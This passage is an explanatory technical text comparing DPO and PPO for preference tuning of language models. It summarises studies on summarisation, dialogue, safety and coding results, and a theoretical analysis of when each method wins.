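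PPO was also more sensitive to sampling temperature. At high temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more probable, its summaries could be as poor as the base model's. For dialogue, the team did not train their own PPO model. They tried a publicly released one but couldn't get it to outperform its base model, and used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO.

Later studies tuned PPO more carefully and mostly found that it performed better. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model separately with DPO and PPO on the same five preference datasets. Some of the labels came from people and some from language models. The table lists their average score with the results of the other studies.

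| Study | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Wins over human-written TL;DR summaries | 61% | 57% |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Wins over human-written TL;DR summaries | 66.6% | 67.6% |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Wins over preferred HH answers, Llama | 61.9% | 32.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Wins over preferred HH answers, Llama 2 | 55% | 57% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Average score on 11 benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.4 |

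DPO's win rate on dialogue is similar in both studies that measured it, while PPO's varies widely. This suggests that PPO can perform well but is easy to get wrong. The small win-rate gap in Xu and colleagues' study understates PPO's lead. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with ties in the rest.

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets on which Ivison and colleagues compared them, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety difference came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena votes, on which DPO had made the model much less safe. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, as DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

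These comparisons would not isolate gradient variance even if every run were perfectly tuned. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and exact optimisation, so that no noise remains. If the reward model and the policy can both represent the right answer, RLHF and DPO perform equally well. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.

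Limited data can also make the methods perform differently. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model trained to rely on only a few features has an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which five matter, these differ by a factor of about 29, ignoring constants. DPO has the larger error because training the policy directly hides the simple structure of the reward. PPO could therefore outperform DPO despite its much noisier gradients.

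### What DPO gives up by not sampling

The DPO loss depends only on completions in the dataset, so it does little to directly restrict what else the policy might write. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and labellers prefer the first. A policy that writes them with probabilities of 99% and 0.99% has the same loss as one that writes them with probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. In the second case, nearly 90% of the probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

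PPO samples from the current policy, so it would soon write some of those other answers. The reward model would score them, and the KL penalty would reduce their reward if the reference model gave them low probability. The reward model could still overrate them, but the policy would get some feedback.

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached by PPO. Their counterexample needs an answer whose probability under the reference model is exactly zero. Ordinary language models give every answer some probability, so the theorem applies less directly to them. DPO can still raise the probability of answers missing from the preference data. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, it raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

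The same team found a larger effect on a dataset that tests whether models answer safely. They started from a Llama 2 model that had never trained on this kind of data. After DPO, 55.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Supervised training on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%, which suggests that much of the problem was the mismatch between the preference data and what the model tended to write.

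Iterative DPO adds sampling back to DPO. In each round, the current policy writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. In one experiment, 99.9% of the answers were safe after four rounds, but they were much less helpful than PPO's according to the dataset's own scoring model. Unlike standard DPO, the iterative version needs a reward model and newly generated text, but it still doesn't need a value network.

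DPO performed poorly on hard programming problems from the CodeContests benchmark, where automatic tests supplied nearly perfect labels. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. Ordinary DPO reduced it to zero and produced many meaningless code fragments. Iterative DPO, which trains on fresh samples, solved only 3.2%. Training with a loss that resembles supervised learning can therefore ruin a policy even without policy-gradient noise.
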